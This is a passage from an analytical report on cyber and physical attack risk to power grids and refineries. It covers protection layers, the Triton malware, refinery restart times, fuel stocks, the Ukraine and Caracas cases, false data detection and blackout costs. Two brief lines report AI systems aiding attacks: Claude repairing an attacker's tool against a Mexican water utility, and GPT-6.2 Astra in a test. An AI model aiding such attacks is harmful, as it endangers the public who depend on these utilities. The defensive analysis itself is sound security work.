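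These conditions make it hard to predict a blackout from how much equipment an attacker can reach. The grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed after losing about 2.5 GW of generation, while CERT Polska's analyses indicated that Poland's grid would have stayed stable even if it had lost all 30 of the wind and solar farms attacked in December 2025. A utility can reduce the uncertainty by simulating the loss of several components at once under different levels of demand, and by checking voltage as well as line loadings and frequency.

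## Working out what would happen at a refinery

When a refinery process goes out of control, protective equipment normally shuts it down. A major explosion usually requires several protections to fail during the same upset. But even a safe shutdown can stop fuel production for weeks, long after the power or the computers are working again.

### From the control loop to the fire crew

Suppose the furnace in front of the crude unit runs too hot. More of the oil turns to vapour, and the pressure in the distillation column rises. The refinery has five layers of protection, and each acts only if the ones before it have not solved the problem. The pressures here are illustrative.

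| Layer | What it does | Does it depend on computers? |
|---|---|---|
| Process control, around 2 bar | The control loop reduces the fuel to the furnace | Yes |
| Alarm and operator, at 2.5 bar | An alarm sounds and an operator cuts the heat | The alarm does; the operator can also work valves by hand |
| Safety instrumented system, at 3 bar | It shuts off the fuel automatically | Usually |
| Mechanical relief, at 3.5 bar | A valve opens and releases vapour to the flare | No |
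| Emergency response, after a leak | Gas detectors, containment walls, firefighters and evacuation limit the harm | Partly |

A spring holds the relief valve shut until the pressure in the column overcomes it, so the valve needs no electricity, sensor or software.

The operator is usually the least dependable of the layers that act before a leak. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), assumes that an operator fails to take the right action about one time in ten, even in a well-designed system. With exceptional care over alarms and training, a company might be able to claim one failure in 100. A serious disturbance can set off so many alarms that operators miss the important ones, so HSE wants alarm systems to put the most urgent first.

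### Why most upsets end in a shutdown

Refineries use shut-off valves that move to a safe position when they lose power or their control signal. A spring closes a furnace's fuel valve unless air pressure holds it open, so a power cut, a severed cable or a failed controller shuts the furnace down. Many safety systems have three sensors and shut equipment down when any two detect a problem, so one faulty sensor can't prevent a necessary shutdown or cause a needless one. HSE advises that trips should not normally reset themselves, so a furnace should stay off until someone decides to relight it.

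On a Wednesday afternoon in June 2026, the power plant at Mexico's Olmeca refinery failed. Staff brought the process units to a safe condition, and the owner, Pemex, said nobody had been at risk. By Friday the refinery was restarting, according to Hydrocarbon Processing's *Mexico's Pemex restarting operations at Olmeca refinery after power failure* (2026).

Shutting down a refinery does not always make it safe. Some chemical reactions release heat and need cooling or stirring until they stop, so HSE treats the loss of even one utility as a possible danger in itself. Units that run these reactions need backup supplies of power or cooling water. Hot equipment can also catch fire during a power failure. When a windstorm cut power to Chevron's El Segundo refinery in California in December 2011, a crude unit caught fire and production stopped for six days, according to Digital Refining.

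### One accident in a million years

Engineers estimate how well the layers work together with a method called layer of protection analysis. It multiplies how often an upset starts by the chance that each layer fails to stop it. Suppose the control loop lets the pressure rise dangerously once in ten years, the operator fails one time in ten, and the safety system and the relief valve each fail one time in 100:

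accidents per year = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

That is one accident in a million years. The inputs are ordinary. HSE does not let companies claim that a standard control system fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous running. *Identifying Independent Protection Layers*, from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, uses 0.01 as the probability that a relief valve fails when needed, though it lists published figures from 0.1 to 0.00001.

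Many different accidents could happen at a refinery. If 100 refineries each had 200 hazards this rare, there would be an accident at one of the refineries about every 50 years.

The multiplication is valid only if the layers fail independently, and they may not, even without an attacker. In a worked example for an Institution of Chemical Engineers conference, Beedle points out that an alarm from the control system is not independent protection when the control system caused the upset. If the operator has no other warning, the 0.1 drops out of the calculation and the expected accident rate is ten times as high. Chambers (2016), of HSE's laboratory, adds that operators both run the process and respond when it goes wrong, so one misunderstanding can both cause an upset and prevent the right response.

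### One intruder in several layers

In an ordinary breakdown, a stuck fuel valve does not make the safety system more likely to fail, but an intruder could cause a process upset, hide it from the operators and disable the safety system. *Securing Automated Safeguards from Cyberattacks* (2023) warns that a single attack can compromise several layers of protection that safety assessments treat as independent.

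The once-in-ten-years figure no longer applies either, because the intruder chooses when the upset happens. The relevant figure is then the chance that an upset leads to an accident.

| What the intruder controls | Calculation | Chance that the upset becomes an accident |
|---|---|---|
| Only the furnace controls | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 100,000 |
| The alarms and operators' screens as well | 1 × 0.01 × 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
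| The safety system as well | 1 × 1 × 0.01 | 1 in 100 |

With the safety system gone, an accident is 1,000 times as likely as when the intruder controls only the furnace. These figures assume that the intruder can push the column to a dangerous pressure, which is difficult.

The safety system has separate equipment, but an intruder can sometimes still reach it through the control system. *Cyber LOPA* (Tantawy, Abdelwahed and Erradi, 2020) explains that the two systems often exchange data so that operators can see readings from both, and that an intruder can use this connection.

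Suppose an intruder who has taken over the control system has a one-in-five chance of also disabling the safety system. The chance that the safety system fails when needed rises from 1 per cent to about 21 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01). Better hardware can lower that figure by less than one percentage point. Tantawy and colleagues show mathematically that once the risk of compromise passes a certain level, a plant cannot meet its safety target even with hardware that never breaks down. The one-in-five figure is only an example, and they acknowledge that researchers still disagree about how to estimate such probabilities.

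The relief valve still fails only one time in 100, no matter how many computers the intruder controls. Marszal's *Security PHA review for analyzing process plant vulnerability to cyberattack* builds a method on this difference. For each hazard, engineers ask whether someone could cause it through a computer and whether every safeguard against it also depends on a computer. If both are true, the plant needs either stronger security for those systems or a safeguard that an intruder cannot reach. Besides relief valves, such safeguards include relays that cut the current to an overloaded motor, according to ISA, a professional society for automation engineers.

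Mechanical protection has limits. A relief valve responds to pressure, so it doesn't protect a furnace tube that is too hot but not over-pressurised. The valve must also be the right size and in good condition. Still, a refinery deciding what to protect first could start with hazards that have no mechanical safeguard.

### Triton, 2017

Intruders have reached a safety system at least once. Between May and September 2017, they put malicious software on the safety system of a foreign refinery, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*. TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks* identifies the site as a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. The plant worked with sulphur, which can cause an explosion if not properly regulated, according to Fortune (2022).

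The software, known as Triton, was supposed to stop the safety system from protecting the plant while everything appeared normal. Instead it caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* explains that a safety controller entered its fail-safe state, which stopped the process and led the owner to investigate. The fail-safe design worked, though the plant lost production.

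US prosecutors charged Evgeny Gladkikh, a programmer at a research institute of the Russian defence ministry. They allege that in 2018 the group researched similar refineries in the US and tried and failed to hack the company that owned them. No court has tried these allegations.

Chemical Processing reports that the intruders reached the safety system through the plant's control system. Tantawy and colleagues later analysed this kind of link between the two systems. The international standard for safety systems, IEC 61511, had already expanded in 2016 to cover deliberate attacks, according to the safety consultancy Kenexis. The new requirement evidently did not make existing plants safe straight away.

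Triton is weak evidence that a refinery would survive a better attempt, because the intruders' own mistake exposed them. AI might make such mistakes less common. In the Mexican water utility case, Claude kept repairing the attacker's main tool as parts of it failed. But a failed change to a safety system is more likely to be noticed than a failed script on an office network, because it may shut down the plant and bring in investigators.

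### What a sudden stop costs

On 1 February 2024, a transformer failure cut power to BP's refinery in Whiting, Indiana, the largest in the US Midwest. BP evacuated all but the most essential workers. Reuters' *BP says power restored, operations stabilized at Whiting, Indiana refinery* (2024) reported the next day that power was back and nobody had been hurt.

The refinery had not restarted by 5 February, although city officials had said BP planned to restart it on the 2nd, according to Argus Media's *BP Whiting refinery 'working toward' restart* (2024). Sources cited in Seba's *BP restoring Indiana refinery to normal operations following a shutdown* (2024) said that inspecting units and pipes for damage could take up to three weeks. Newsday reported that normal operations resumed more than six weeks after the power failure.

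Residents smelled the flaring more than 20 miles from Whiting, according to Transport Topics' *BP Oil Refinery in Indiana Resumes Operations*, and fuel prices in the region stayed high for weeks.

| Refinery | What stopped it | How long it took to recover |
|---|---|---|
| El Segundo, 2011 | Power cut, followed by a fire | 6 days |
| Whiting, 2024 | Transformer failure | More than 6 weeks |
| Joliet, Illinois, 2024 | Power cut in a storm | 24 days before the restart began |
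| Five Repsol refineries in Spain, 2025 | National blackout | About a week, by the company's estimate |
| Moscow, 2026 | Drone attacks | At least 6 months, by a June forecast |

The Joliet dates come from the US Energy Information Administration's *Midwest refinery outages increase regional gasoline prices* (2024). The last row shows that physical destruction can prolong an outage. In late June, Hydrocarbon Processing's *Moscow oil refinery hit by drone attacks is unlikely to resume production* (2026) reported that the refinery was unlikely to restart that year.

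Restarting is slow because the units depend on one another and staff have to heat them gradually. Repsol expected to take three days to restart its crude units and five to seven for the conversion units that follow them, according to Argus Media's *Repsol sees Spanish refineries back to normal in a week* (2025). Heavy oil left in hot equipment can turn into coke, a hard carbon deposit, and some materials solidify as they cool. Repsol's chief executive said the company had been fortunate to avoid such damage. Even so, The Olive Press' *Repsol faces €170 million loss from Spanish power outages* (2025) put the blackout's cost at about €100 million for the five refineries and €40 million for three chemical plants. Smaller power disruptions added €30 million.

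A restart can also be dangerous. Emerson's *Making refinery safety a top priority* says that refineries spend less than 10 per cent of their time starting up or shutting down but have 20 to 30 per cent of their safety incidents then. If those figures are right, incidents are at least two to four times as frequent per hour during these periods as in normal running. Emerson sells safety equipment and gives no source for the figures. Before relighting a furnace after a cyberattack, staff would also have to check that nobody had altered the control programs or safety settings.

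An undamaged grid is usually back within hours or days, but a refinery that trips can lose weeks of production even if nothing breaks.

### How power and fuel failures feed each other

A refinery needs electricity for its pumps, compressors and controls. In February 2021, a severe freeze in Texas shut about 3.7 million barrels a day of refining capacity, or 20 per cent of the US total. The causes included power cuts, a shortage of natural gas and frost damage to the plants (Hack, 2021, *Cold weather led to refinery shutdowns in U.S. Gulf Coast region*).

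The disruption continued after the cold ended. In the week ending 26 February, US refineries ran at a record low of 56 per cent of capacity, and those in the Gulf Coast region at 41 per cent (Sims, *US refinery utilisation plummets to record low due to February's winter storm*, 2021). Refineries around Houston were slower to restart than others in Texas because their power cuts had lasted longer, according to S&P Global's *Beaumont, Corpus Christi refineries beginning restarts as Houston area lags behind* (2021).

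How long a refinery took to restart also depended on how it got through the freeze. Motiva's Port Arthur refinery had kept hot oil circulating through its equipment and restarted after about a week. ExxonMobil's Baytown refinery had damage to rotating machinery that might take another two weeks to repair, according to Industrial Info Resources' *IIR Top Refining News Today* (2021).

More than six weeks after the storm, two of the 18 or more refineries that had gone down were still offline. Transport Topics' *Deep-Freeze Issues Linger at US Refineries* describes another Port Arthur plant, owned by Total, where the catalytic cracker failed in late March. The smaller crude unit also had to stop because it had nowhere to send the oil that the cracker normally processed.

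Texas is an imperfect guide to a cyberattack because the cold damaged refineries directly as well as cutting their power. The Spanish blackout of 28 April 2025 is a better guide because it began with excessive voltage on a mild day. It stopped refineries with a combined capacity of about 1.35 million barrels a day, according to figures in Argus Media's *Spanish refineries, petchems restart after power outage* (2025). Power returned to all of Repsol's refineries that evening, and the one in Bilbao restarted first because it received electricity from France. Although the outage lasted less than a day, refineries lost about a week of normal production. Spain's second-largest refiner, Moeve, blamed most of a fall in core profit on the cost of stopping and restarting its two refineries, according to Reuters' *Spanish Oil Company Moeve's Profit Falls on Blackout Impact* (2025).

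Fuel shortages affect the power supply much more slowly. The large grids of the US and mainland Europe burn little refined oil, so losing a refinery does not directly remove much generation. But backup generators and repair trucks run on diesel. A hospital with three days of fuel needs a delivery to get through a five-day blackout, and the terminal that loads the fuel trucks needs electricity too. S&P Global (2021) reported that the Texas freeze cut power to fuel terminals as well as refineries.

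If repair crews also ran short of fuel, the blackout would last longer and delay the refineries further. The blackout in Spain and Portugal was too short to test this, because their grids were back within 16 hours. This feedback becomes a serious concern when a blackout outlasts the fuel that hospitals, utilities and telephone companies keep on site.

### How many days storage can cover

A rough estimate of how long stored fuel can cover a refinery outage is:

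days of cover = usable stock / (daily demand − remaining daily supply)

The Whiting refinery normally makes about 333,000 barrels of petrol and diesel a day. Over the first four weeks of its outage, stocks of the two fuels in the US midcontinent fell by 7 million barrels to 89.5 million, according to Argus Media's *Whiting outage depletes midcon road fuel stocks* (2024). This drop of 250,000 barrels a day is less than Whiting's normal output, so extra supply from elsewhere or weak demand must have covered the difference.

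The region could not have used all its stock, since some of it fills pipelines and the bottoms of tanks. If a fifth of the original 96.5 million barrels was usable, the reserve was about 19.3 million. The calculation below assumes that supply and demand matched before the outage and that no replacement fuel arrives.

| Refineries of Whiting's size out of action | Daily shortfall | Days until the usable stock runs out |
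|---|---|---|
| One | 333,000 barrels | 58 |
| Two | 666,000 barrels | 29 |
| Four | 1,332,000 barrels | 14 |

One refinery could be out for six weeks, about as long as Whiting was, without using up the reserve. If two were out for that long, the region would run short for the last 13 days. If four were out, even a normal restart, which Sims says takes 8 to 14 days, would use up almost the whole reserve. Attacks on several refineries in one region are therefore much more serious than the same number of attacks spread across a country.

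Governments can release emergency stocks. After the blackout, Spain temporarily cut its required reserves from 92 days of consumption to 88. If Spanish refineries had supplied all the country's fuel and produced nothing for a week, the four days' worth of fuel this freed would have covered more than half of the loss. In practice, imports and a gradual restart would also cover some of it.

Prices rise well before storage is empty. During the Joliet outage in 2024, Midwest petrol stocks were only 4 to 7 per cent below their five-year average, but on 29 July petrol in Chicago cost 23 per cent more than the US average. High prices help the remaining stock last by reducing demand and attracting fuel from other regions. Panic buying makes it run out sooner, as happened after the Colonial Pipeline shutdown, because drivers can empty filling stations faster than trucks can refill them.

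## Testing whether cyber and physical attacks could coincide

Grids and fuel stocks can usually absorb a single loss, so an attacker who wants serious disruption needs several failures at the same time. These could be failures at many sites, failures in both the power and fuel industries, or a cyberattack combined with physical damage.

### What "simultaneous" can mean

| Meaning | What the attacker needs | Closest real case |
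|---|---|---|
| Many sites at once | Access to every site, kept until the chosen moment | Polish wind and solar farms, 2025; US water utilities, 2026 |
| Power and fuel at once | Knowledge of two kinds of plant, or a blackout wide enough to stop refineries | No known attack; Spain's 2025 blackout did it by accident |
| Cyber and physical together | Network access that works on the day, and people or machines that can reach the site | Ukraine, 2022; possibly Caracas, 2026 |

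Timing matters most on the grid, where losses have to come within about half an hour of each other to defeat the N-1 rule. Refineries recover so slowly that two attacks ten days apart might still leave both plants down at the same time.

Stopping power and fuel together may not take two attacks, because a wide enough blackout also stops refineries, as happened in Spain.

Hitting many sites takes coordination, which GovAI considers the main constraint on the very largest grid attacks, with their dozens to hundreds of targets.

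### Ukraine, October 2022

On 10 October 2022, part of Ukraine lost power just as Russia began several days of missile strikes on the country's infrastructure. Investigators for the security company Mandiant blamed the outage on Sandworm, a hacking group that works for Russian military intelligence, and concluded that the hackers had probably opened circuit breakers at substations (Proska, Wolfram and colleagues, 2023, *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*). Missiles also struck the city where the hacked organization was located.

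The intruders had been in the organisation's network since at least June and may have had access to its control system for up to three months. A date on one of their files suggests that they could have attacked about three weeks earlier. They may have been waiting for a particular moment, but Mandiant did not have enough evidence to judge whether the outage and the missile strikes were linked. RUSI's *Layered Ambiguity*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, presents them as coordinated. Coordination is plausible because both attackers worked for the same military, but the timing is the only public evidence for it.

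Two days after the outage, Sandworm wiped data from the victim's office computers but left the control system alone, even though the group had tried to remove its traces from that system and wiping it would have helped. Proska and colleagues think different people or teams may have failed to coordinate. If so, an experienced state group had trouble synchronising two parts of a cyberattack on one organisation, even without having to coordinate them with missile strikes.

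The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023) calls the outage temporary. Mandiant did not publish how many people lost power or for how long, so it is impossible to say how much the intrusion added to the damage from the missiles.

### Caracas, January 2026

US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026, and parts of the city lost power during the raid. President Trump said "a certain expertise that we have" had turned off the lights, and many people took this to mean a cyberattack. Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) reported that former officials and security experts saw signs of one.

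The physical damage is better documented. Venezuela's state electricity company said the attack had severely damaged two substations, and Airwars (2026), which monitors civilian harm in wars, confirmed their locations. CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes damage at a third substation. Grid and military specialists who saw the footage told CyberScoop that this damage could have caused the outages without a cyberattack.

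The evidence that hackers cut the power comes mainly from unnamed officials. SecurityWeek's *New Reports Reinforce Cyberattack’s Role in Maduro Capture Blackout* relays their account from the *New York Times*, and Defense One (2026) also reports that cyber operations caused a temporary blackout. Officials speaking on the record have been vaguer. In *Statement of Ms. Katherine Sutton*, Sutton (2026), the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, told Congress that the operation had succeeded by "layering multiple effects". In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, Rudd (2026), the head of US Cyber Command, confirmed that his staff had integrated "cyber effects" into the mission but did not say that these effects had cut the power.

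Accounts of how long the outage lasted also differ. A Venezuelan engineer told CyberScoop that a few areas lost power for minutes and others for a couple of hours. According to SecurityWeek, power returned within minutes for most people but took up to 36 hours near the military base where US forces seized Maduro. SC Media reports up to three days for the same neighbourhoods. SecurityWeek and SC Media both draw on the *New York Times*, so one of their figures is probably a mistake.

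The length of the outages is only weak evidence that hackers caused the short ones and broken equipment caused the long ones. Operators can restore power within minutes even after physical damage, if they can route it around the damaged substation. The Venezuelan grid had also been failing for years. RUSI notes that one dam supplies 70 to 80 per cent of the country's electricity, and that poor maintenance makes a deliberate outage hard to tell from an ordinary fault.

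It is well established that weapons damaged the grid and that a cyber operation accompanied the raid, but it is still uncertain whether the cyber operation caused any of the outages.

The resources involved are clearer. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *In Wake of Venezuela, Nonkinetic Effects 'at the Forefront'* reports that the operation used 150 aircraft. According to Defense One, the US military has a dedicated cell to fit cyber operations, electronic warfare and similar measures into its plans. Mark Montgomery, a retired rear admiral, told CyberScoop that finding the cyber targets had probably taken months, compared with days for the physical ones. Few attackers could assemble these resources, though a less ambitious attack would need fewer.

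A few weeks earlier, in December 2025, a cyberattack took down the website of Venezuela's state oil company, PDVSA, which reportedly suspended cargo deliveries. PDVSA blamed the US, but independent researchers have not confirmed this, according to RUSI. Even if the same government was behind both incidents, they came weeks apart, and there is no report that the December attack disabled refinery equipment.

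### Physical attacks without hackers

Physical attacks alone have caused some of the longest energy outages. In April 2013, gunfire damaged 17 transformers at the Metcalf substation in California. The utility avoided a major blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took 27 days. In September 2019, drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil-processing plant and the Khurais oil field, cutting Saudi output by about 5.7 million barrels a day, roughly half the total. The state oil company said it had restored production within about two weeks.

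Ukraine's drone campaign against Russian refineries is the best evidence on physical attacks on many sites. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone attacks halted two refineries run by Russian oil giant Rosneft* (2026) reported in September that three of Russia's six largest diesel-producing refineries had shut down or sharply cut output. Within days at the start of November, drones hit three refineries that together handle about a tenth of Russia's refining (Zoria, *Three Russian refineries hit since Friday handle roughly 10% of Russia’s refining*, 2026).

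| Site | Effect | Time to repair or restart |
|---|---|---|
| Metcalf substation, 2013 | 17 transformers damaged, no major blackout | 27 days |
| Abqaiq and Khurais, 2019 | About half of Saudi oil output lost | About two weeks to restore output |
| Orsk refinery, August 2026 | Complete shutdown | Up to six months, by an official estimate |
| Perm refinery, August 2026 | Complete shutdown | Up to two weeks, by industry estimates |

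The Orsk estimate comes from The Moscow Times' *Orsk Refinery Shutters for 6 Months After Ukrainian Attack* (2026), and the Perm estimate from Meduza, citing Reuters. Drones halted Perm again on 25 September, five weeks after the August attack, which was the second to stop the refinery that year. Ukraine has had to attack repeatedly because some refineries restart quickly. Others recover slowly, and The Irish Times' *How Vladimir Putin’s refinery dream became a target for Ukraine* (2026) found damage still visible from space months after the strikes.

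By November, Russia was refining about 400,000 tonnes of crude a day, down from more than 700,000, according to unnamed industry sources in EconoTimes' *Russian Refinery Processing Falls 45% After Ukrainian Drone Attacks* (2026). That is a drop of roughly 2.2 million barrels a day. Even Ukraine, which is at war and has a large supply of drones, needed a long campaign to cut Russian refining by a little under half.

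### The arithmetic of ten sites

Suppose an attacker needs ten sites to fail together, and each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of success. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all ten succeed is:

0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006

That is about 6 in a million. Even if each attempt succeeded 90 per cent of the time, all ten would succeed only about a third of the time.

An attacker who needs only some of the ten has a much better chance.

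| Sites that must fail, out of ten attempts | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0006 per cent |
| 7 | 1 per cent |
| 5 | 15 per cent |
| 3 | 62 per cent |

More attempts also help the attacker. If an attacker makes 30 attempts and needs any ten sites to fail, the chance of success is about 41 per cent. This is a reason to worry about AI agents that can make each attempt with few resources, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the Zero Energy test. But the calculation only holds if the sites are interchangeable. Losing ten small substations scattered across a country may do far less harm than losing three that supply the same city.

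Shared equipment changes the calculation more than anything else. If all ten sites use the same controller, configured the same way by a contractor, one method may work at every site or at none. The chance that all ten fail is then 30 per cent, about 50,000 times higher than if the sites failed independently. Even a 5 per cent chance that such a shared weakness existed and worked at every site would account for nearly all the risk of ten failures.

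Relying on one shared method is also riskier for the attacker. The chance that all ten attempts fail is 70 per cent, compared with about 3 per cent if the attempts are independent, and a single software update could close off every site. A defender who finds out which sites share equipment, suppliers or remote-access accounts therefore learns where a mass attack is most likely and where one repair would help most.

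An intruder who waits for the right moment also risks being found. Suppose defenders have a 2 per cent chance each day of finding the intruder at any one site. Over three weeks, the intruder has a 65 per cent chance of staying hidden at one site, but only a 1.4 per cent chance at all ten. Once one company finds the intruder, it can warn the others.

Adding a physical attack to a cyberattack can make success more or less likely, depending on whether the plan needs both to work. If the cyberattack works 30 per cent of the time and the physical attack 80 per cent, a plan that needs both succeeds 24 per cent of the time. A plan that needs only one succeeds 86 per cent of the time, six points more than the physical attack alone. RUSI argues that bombing infrastructure is more certain than hacking it, and that cyber operations are better at gathering information and causing confusion. An attacker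 who already has bombs or drones may therefore use hacking mainly to delay the response.

### What AI changes in planning and timing

Software can open a breaker or change a furnace's temperature, but for a physical attack, such as shooting at a transformer, someone has to supply people, drones or other machines and get them to the site. AI can help fly the drones, so an attacker may need fewer pilots, but someone still has to buy, store and launch them. These preparations give police and intelligence services chances to notice the plot that they would not have with a purely digital attack.

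AI helps attackers more with the cyber part of a coordinated attack than with the physical part. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyberattacks have not had broad, lasting effects because attackers have struggled to predict what their attacks will do, work within complex secrecy rules, and find enough experts. He expects AI to help mainly with the shortage of experts. This matters for coordination because a team that could study three networks at a time might study 30 with AI agents.

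If Montgomery is right that cyber targets take months and physical ones take days, faster cyber work would also make a joint attack easier to schedule. In the ten-site example, an intruder who had to stay hidden for three days would go undetected at every site about 55 per cent of the time, compared with 1.4 per cent over three weeks. Preparing that quickly would be difficult, and AI can help defenders find intruders sooner. Rudd reports that Cyber Command is investing in AI for attack and defence.

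An ordinary script can issue commands at the same second. It is harder to ensure that every intrusion still works, the weather suits the drones and the grid is under enough strain. AI could track these conditions and revise the plan when one changed, but it could not make the grid predictable. Operators in Spain were surprised by how their own grid behaved. If the attackers relied on one AI service, the provider could stop all the attempts by closing an account, but it could not do so if they ran an open-weight model themselves.

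States and well-organised armed groups still have the advantage in the physical part of a joint attack. AI most helps groups that already have people or drones but lack hackers, and is much less help to hackers who have no one on the ground.

### How a control room spots a false reading

In a joint attack, intruders might try to hide physical damage from the control room so that operators respond too late. Operators combine many meter readings into a best estimate of what the whole grid is doing and look for readings that do not fit, which gives them a check against such deception. The regional coordinator's software for making such estimates was not working properly on the afternoon of the 2003 blackout.

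In its simplest form, the method uses this equation:

z = Hx + e

Here z is the list of meter readings, and x is the state of the grid, usually the voltage angles at its substations, which determine how much power flows along each line. H describes what each meter should read for a given state, and e is the small random error in the readings. The software finds the estimate x̂ that best fits the readings, then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, which is the difference between the actual readings and those expected from the estimate. It raises an alarm if the residual is too large.

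Take the town from the earlier example, which draws 180 MW through three equal lines. Because the lines share the load equally, the state is a single number, the flow on each line. There are four meters, one on each line and one measuring the whole town's supply, so H is the list 1, 1, 1, 3. The true flow is 60 MW per line, but someone has changed the meter on line 2 to read 24 MW. Leaving out random errors and giving each meter equal weight, the best fit is:

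x̂ = (60 + 24 + 60 + 3 × 180) / (1² + 1² + 1² + 3²) = 684 / 12 = 57 MW

| Meter | Reading (MW) | Expected from the estimate (MW) | Residual (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line 1 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Line 2 | 24 | 57 | −33 |
| Line 3 | 60 | 57 | 3 |
| Whole town | 180 | 171 | 9 |

The overall size of the residual is the square root of the sum of the squares, about 34 MW. If the alarm threshold is 5 MW, the false reading triggers the alarm. The meter on line 2 has by far the largest residual, so the software removes it and repeats the calculation. The estimate becomes 60 MW, and the other three readings fit it exactly.

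The redundant meters make the alarm possible. If the town had only the meter on line 2, the estimate would be 24 MW, the residual would be zero and no alarm would go off.

The test can also reveal an unreported outage. If line 2 trips, the meters read 90, 0, 90 and 180 MW. These readings do not fit a network with three working lines, so the residual rises to about 73 MW.

But the test checks only whether the readings agree with one another and with the model of the grid, so false readings that are consistent with both can pass it. Lakshminarayana, Belmega and Poor (2019) explain in *Moving-Target Defense for Detecting Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids* that the test catches such an attack no more often than it raises a false alarm on a normal day.

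### Defences against consistent false data

Running the grid cautiously already makes these attacks harder. Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks*, simulated attacks on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 connection points. They assumed the attacker knew exactly how the operators ran the grid. Because the grid followed the N-1 rule, which requires it to keep working after losing any single component, false data alone did not overload any lines. To cause an overload, the attacker had to control a large share of the meters and also physically disconnect part of the grid.

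Under the N-1 rule, the attacker therefore needs a joint cyber and physical attack, which is difficult to coordinate. This result comes from one simulated grid and applies to attacks that falsify readings, not to those in which intruders open breakers directly, as in Ukraine.

Operators can also protect some of the meters. Phasor measurement units record voltage and its angle with precise time stamps, and an intruder should not be able to change the readings from secured units. Because covering a whole grid takes many units, *Preventing Outages under Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attack with Secured PMUs* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) looked for the smallest number that would stop a joint attack from overloading and tripping further lines, even if the attack went undetected. On a standard test grid with 118 nodes, this took 71 per cent fewer units than full coverage. The protection did not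 depend on secrecy, because the simulated attacker knew where the secured units were.

Lakshminarayana and colleagues point out that many of the units get their time from GPS, which an attacker can imitate, and that replacing old meters is expensive. They suggest changing the grid slightly from time to time so that an attacker's knowledge of it goes out of date. Devices on some lines can do this by adjusting reactance, which affects how much power flows along a line. False data based on the old values would no longer match the grid and could set off the alarm.

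Every loop in the network needs at least one such device. A connected grid with N nodes and L lines therefore needs L − N + 1 devices, so a grid with four nodes and five lines needs two. Each adjustment can move power away from the cheapest routes, so Lakshminarayana and colleagues propose changing only some of the lines at a time. They tested the idea only in simulations.

Another approach uses AI to look for patterns that the residual test misses. *A Transformer-Based Mixture-of-Experts Framework for False Data Injection Attack Detection and Localization* (2026) proposes a model that detects false data and estimates its location in the grid. Such a model could supplement the residual test, but operators would need to check how often it raised false alarms.

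Protective relays do not depend on the control room's estimate of the grid's state, so they can disconnect an overloaded line even if the operators' screens show nothing wrong. The operators would still need to find out what had happened, which they can do by phoning a neighbouring utility or sending a crew to the substation. Utilities can practise these checks in exercises that combine cyber and physical attacks.

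## Judging how large and how likely a disruption is

A blackout could cost anywhere from millions to hundreds of billions of dollars, depending on how many people lose power and for how long. Larger attacks are harder to carry out and more likely to provoke a military response, so an estimate of likelihood means little unless it specifies the size of the attack.

### What a $100 billion attack would take

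In his July 2026 report for GovAI, Matthew van der Merwe worked out what an attacker would have to do to the US grid to cause $100 billion in economic damage. He estimated that about 100 million people would have to lose power for roughly a week.

He examined two ways of doing this. An attacker could physically damage equipment the grid cannot run without, or set off a cascading failure and then keep the power off. Keeping it off matters because crews can usually restore an undamaged grid within hours or days.

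Van der Merwe found that the main obstacle to either approach is organisation, rather than any single narrow technical problem. The attacker would need many different skills and would have to coordinate their use across dozens or hundreds of targets. This is awkward for AI developers, who can test whether a model has a particular skill much more easily than whether it could run an operation of that size.

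### People, days and dollars

One measure of a blackout's size is person-days, the number of people without power multiplied by the number of days. GovAI's scenario is 700 million person-days, so the $100 billion estimate is about $143 per person per day. The US economy produces roughly $250 per person per day, so the estimate amounts to losing a little over half of normal output.

Other evidence supports a figure of about that size. Dragos and the consultancy Brattle Group estimate that an outage affecting 100,000 customers would cost nearly $39 million a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. That is nearly $390 per customer per day, or about $156 per person if each customer account serves 2.5 people.

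Counting customers rather than people also affects comparisons with past attacks. GovAI's 700 million person-days is about 12,000 times the roughly 56,000 customer-days lost in Ukraine in 2015, but only about 5,000 times the Ukrainian loss when both are counted in people. Either ratio fits GovAI's description of a gap of four orders of magnitude.

The table applies the $143 rate to several outages. It assumes that people were without power for an average of 12 hours in Spain and Portugal and one day in North America.

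| Outage | Person-days without power | Cost at $143 per person-day |
|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | 140,000 | $20 million |
| Spain and Portugal, 2025 | 30 million | $4.3 billion |
| North America, 2003 | 50 million | $7.2 billion |
| A $10 billion attack | 70 million | $10 billion |
| GovAI's scenario | 700 million | $100 billion |

The rate suits the US and probably overstates the cost in Ukraine, where incomes are much lower. Its result for the 2003 blackout falls within the official range of $4 billion to $10 billion for US losses, though that range is in 2003 prices.

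### The Lloyd's scenario

*Business Blackout*, a scenario published in 2015 by the insurance market Lloyd's and the University of Cambridge, has a similar number of victims and much higher costs. Malicious software damages 50 generators in the north-eastern US, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power. The total cost to the economy is $243 billion in the mildest version and more than $1 trillion in the most extreme.

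| | Mildest | Middle | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generators damaged | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Time to restore 90 per cent of power | 2 weeks | 3 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Average time without power | 3.8 days | 8.1 days | 13.8 days |
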